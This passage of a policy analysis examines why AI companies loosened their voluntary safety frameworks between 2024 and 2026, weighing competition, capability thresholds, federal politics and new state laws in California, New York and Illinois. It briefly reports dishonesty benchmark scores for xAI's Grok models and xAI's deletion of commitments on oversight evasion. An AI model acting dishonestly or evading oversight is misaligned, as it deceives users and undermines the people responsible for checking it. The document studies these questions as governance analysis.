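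Anthropic had done much the same in October 2024, when it weakened 47 of 57. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pausing scaling or delaying release whenever it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. The second version replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve interim measures. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to pause training if its security fell short. When RSP 3.0 dropped the pause commitment in 2026, it completed a change Anthropic had begun 16 months earlier.

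xAI's move from "would" to "may" also came before SB 53 was law. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for it.

These revisions show that companies weakened their promises even without the threat of a penalty. The coming rules may still have influenced the revisions, though. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter say that AI companies gave several rounds of feedback during nine months of work. OpenAI could therefore have seen drafts of the Code before April 2025, and a cautious company might have started to cut back its promises early. But the Code was going to be voluntary, and nobody yet knew whether California would pass a law, so this seems a less likely explanation than commercial pressure.

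### Competition

The companies themselves most often cite competition as the reason for the changes. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

In July 2024, before the Code or SB 53 existed, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety commitments that cut into returns. Gallagher quotes the prediction in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, the group that accused OpenAI of violating SB 53.

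The frameworks also support this explanation. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each added text that lets them consider a competitor's conduct when they set safeguards or decide whether to release a model. Meta changed its measure for critical-risk models from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". The next day, it launched a model that, according to Fortune, seemed to put it back in the AI race.

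But competition is also a convenient reason to give, because a company that blames its rivals doesn't have to admit that its own model was about to cross a safety threshold. Competition had also begun before most of these companies made their promises, so it doesn't by itself explain why they withdrew those promises when they did. It also can't explain why they added risks such as manipulation to their frameworks, which means more work and has no obvious commercial benefit.

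### Models that reached the old limits

A capability threshold places little burden on a company until one of its models approaches it. Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" under Anthropic's old policy, though he did not think the company had made any unreasonable calls because of it. Anthropic removed the AI R&D-4 threshold just as it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached it, but kept its ASL-3 protections against biological weapons, which it already had in place. This is what one would expect if the company was dropping the commitments that had become too burdensome to keep.

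xAI's MASK limit had an even shorter life in practice. Gallagher reports that a week after xAI published the limit of 50% in August 2025, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that acts independently on a user's computer. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

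This gave xAI a motive to remove the limit, but the timing only loosely supports that explanation. xAI repeated the limit unchanged in December 2025, four months after exceeding it, and deleted it only when it rewrote the whole document around the Code the following June. Old models and a new law may both have contributed to the deletion.

OpenAI is the clearest case of a developer revising its framework in response to a model's capabilities. It decided to rewrite its Preparedness Framework after concluding that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. Of the rival explanations, model capabilities best account for which thresholds changed, but they explain little of the changes to governance or outside review, which don't depend on how capable a model is.

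### Federal politics

On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). SB 53 was due to take effect three weeks later, so a company that expected the order to succeed had a reason to wait. Anthropic and xAI still published their new documents that month. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft did not, but they already had frameworks they could use in the meantime.

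The White House then recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws. Gallagher notes that the recommendations included no federal requirement for safety frameworks. This political climate may have made it easier to loosen voluntary policies, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic said the company had expected a more favourable political environment by 2026. But Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic do not mention federal policy in the change logs of their 2026 frameworks, so the evidence for this explanation is mostly the timing and Bowman's remark.

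OpenAI's proposal suggests that it could accept the state laws. On 2 June 2026, it called for Congress to write SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois bill into federal law and then override the states, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". The Institute for Security and Technology warns that if Congress overrode the states first, the state duties would disappear before the federal government had the testing methods to replace them. On 10 June, Anthropic proposed a stricter system in which the government could block the release of models that failed its tests.

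### New York and Illinois

Neither of the later state laws is in force yet. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026.

| | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
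| Independent audits | None | Every year, from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's RAISE Act became more like California's SB 53 before it was finalized. Legislators cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million and adopted SB 53's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that they also dropped an audit requirement after heavy industry lobbying. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the yearly audit as the main difference between Illinois's law and those of the other two states. Latham & Watkins (2026) is the source for the audit start date and the Illinois penalties.

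RAISE had some influence before it took effect, since Microsoft cites it in its change log and its rule on scope. The Illinois law came too late to explain most of the revisions. Only three came after the governor signed it, one from Naver and two from Anthropic, and Anthropic's stated reasons concern its own thresholds. Companies could have anticipated the bill, as OpenAI clearly did in its June proposal, but nothing in their frameworks suggests that the bill influenced the revisions.

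### The argument that the laws hold commitments in place

When Anthropic announced its compliance framework, it argued that under SB 53 safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later", even if models become more powerful or competition increases. These two pressures best explain why developers loosened their voluntary policies. SB 53 might counter them because it requires a company to publish its framework, follow it and justify any material change. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, made a similar case for RAISE, which she described as "holding the biggest developers accountable for their safety and transparency protocols" (quoted in Davis Polk, 2026).

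Microsoft's framework offers some support. In 2025, Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it couldn't sufficiently mitigate, and it kept that sentence word for word in 2026. In the same month, Anthropic dropped its general pause commitment from the RSP, which it regards as voluntary. But in April, Meta weakened both of its rules on stopping, in what is presumably its legal framework.

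xAI's June revision is the strongest evidence against Anthropic's claim. xAI deleted sentences on oversight evasion and internal audits that it had added for SB 53, and published no explanation that Zhu could find. If the law covers xAI and the changes were material, this was the quiet abandonment that SB 53 was supposed to prevent. California could still act on it, but the law did not stop xAI from making the change.

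A company can also keep its framework's wording and dispute what it requires. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google released an updated version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later said that Google had run additional ones. Nobody outside the company could determine whether these evaluations were enough to meet the framework's terms.

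Anthropic made its claim before SB 53 took effect, so it was a prediction. Confirming it would require a case in which a company wanted to drop a commitment but kept it because of the law. There would normally be no public record of such a decision, so the effect could be real but very hard to prove. California's legislative staff had modest expectations of the bill, and the State Assembly analysis of September 2025 calls its approach "very light-touch".

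### The argument that penalties reward vague wording

The opposing argument is that if the law penalises a company for breaking its own framework, the safest framework for the company is a short one with few firm promises. Gallagher argues that Anthropic acted on this logic. She describes the FCF as "significantly thinner" than the RSP, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations, and expects the rest of the industry to copy it.

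OpenAI's documents also fit this argument. In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, based on a specific safeguard in the Preparedness Framework. The compliance framework that OpenAI published in May has no such safeguard.

However, the FCF's wording is firmer in at least one place. In RSP 2.2, Anthropic said it would develop plans for security audits and expected these to include independent validation, sampling of controls and tests by renowned experts. In the FCF, it states that security controls "are regularly tested and independently reviewed". This is far less detailed, but it describes an existing practice rather than a plan. A regulator might find the FCF's sentence easier to enforce, although a modest review would satisfy it.

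The critics' arguments are also in tension. Gallagher argues that a $1 million penalty does little to deter a company like OpenAI, which she says is valued at $730 billion. If so, it should also do little to change how OpenAI's lawyers draft a framework. Bad publicity, private lawsuits and the EU's much larger fines might still make them cautious. But vague wording was common before any of these penalties applied, as OpenAI's and xAI's 2025 revisions show, so the penalties can explain only part of the vagueness.

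Gallagher cites Dean Ball's view that SB 53's lack of detailed rules is arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. She accepts that policymakers shouldn't write the technical rules, but doesn't want companies to write them either. She points to financial accounting in the United States, where a federal regulator oversees an independent expert body that sets the standards.

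The critics have no direct evidence of motive, such as a draft in which lawyers changed "will" to "may" because of SB 53. The withdrawn versions of the FCF would help a little, because readers could see whether Anthropic's promises became vaguer once the law applied. The Illinois audits may help more, because from 2028 auditors will check whether companies have followed their own standards and will have to decide how to treat promises that are too vague to test.
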